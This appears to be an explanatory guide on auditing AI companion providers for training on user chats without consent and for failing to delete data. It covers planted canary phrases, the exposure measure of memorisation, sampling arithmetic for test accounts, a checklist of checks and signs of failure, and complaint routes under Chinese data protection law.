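An auditor can plant markers to check whether a provider trains on chats without consent. The auditor opens test accounts that the provider can't recognise as tests and types an invented health detail with a unique phrase into each one, for example "the nurse at the HIV clinic calls me Copper Walnut". The auditor consents to training on half of the accounts and refuses it on the other half. After the next training run, the auditor searches the training files for the phrases. If any phrase from the second half appears, that is a clear violation.

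The provider might not hand over all its files, so the auditor should also test the model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a suitable measure in 2019, called exposure. If the two words come from a list of 1,000, there are *N* = 1 million ordered pairs. The auditor has the model assign a probability to each pair in that sentence and finds the rank *r* of the real one. The exposure is:

log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*

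If the model ranks the planted pair fourth, its exposure is about 17.9. A model that was not trained on the phrase would typically rank the pair around the middle, for an exposure of about 1. Its chance of ranking the pair fourth or better is 4 in a million.

The consenting accounts serve as a control. If the model hasn't memorised their phrases either, a low score for the accounts that refused doesn't show that the provider kept their chats out of training. Words are safer markers than phone numbers, which a provider's cleaning software would probably remove even if it kept the rest of the message.

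The auditor needs many accounts because companies train on samples of conversations. Suppose a provider trains on a random 2 percent of conversations and ignores whether users consented. If 50 accounts refuse consent and hold one conversation each, there is a 36 percent chance that none of those conversations is selected. With 149 accounts, the chance that at least one is selected rises to 95 percent. Real-name registration makes it hard to open that many accounts in secret, so a regulator may have to arrange them.

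For each request, the deletion log should record when the user deleted the chat, when each store removed it and when the last backup containing it expires. An entry marked "deleted" doesn't prove that the data is gone, so the auditor should search for the IDs of recently deleted conversations in the chat database, memory, search index, labels and training queue. The auditor could also restore a backup made before the deletions on an isolated machine, to check whether the provider's software deletes those conversations again.

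### A checklist

| Check | Who can do it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | User | The app shows no filing number, or the number leads to another product |
| Consent to training on sensitive chats | User | The only request is inside the general terms |
| Default setting | User | The switch for sensitive chats is already on |
| Refusal | User | The app removes memory or blocks the companion |
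| Copy | User | The file leaves out replies or memory notes, or the user can only take screenshots |
| Deletion | User | The companion recalls a fact that the user mentioned only in a deleted chat |
| Safety assessment | Regulator | The section on training data gives no figures on consent |
| Consent records | Auditor | The provider can't link an excerpt to a dated consent |
| Respect for refusals | Auditor | A marker from an account that refused appears in a training set or a model |
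| Deletion in every store | Auditor | The log says "done", but a search still finds the conversation |
| Contractors | Auditor | An annotation company still holds excerpts after its contract has ended |

A user who finds a failure should keep the screen recordings and complain to the provider first, since Article 21 of the Measures requires the provider to reply by a deadline it has set itself. She can then complain to the regulator, which must handle the complaint promptly and tell her the result under PIPL Article 65. If the provider refuses her request to copy or delete her data, she can also sue under PIPL Article 50. In court, her recording of the companion repeating a deleted locker number may be the best evidence she can get without access to the company's systems.
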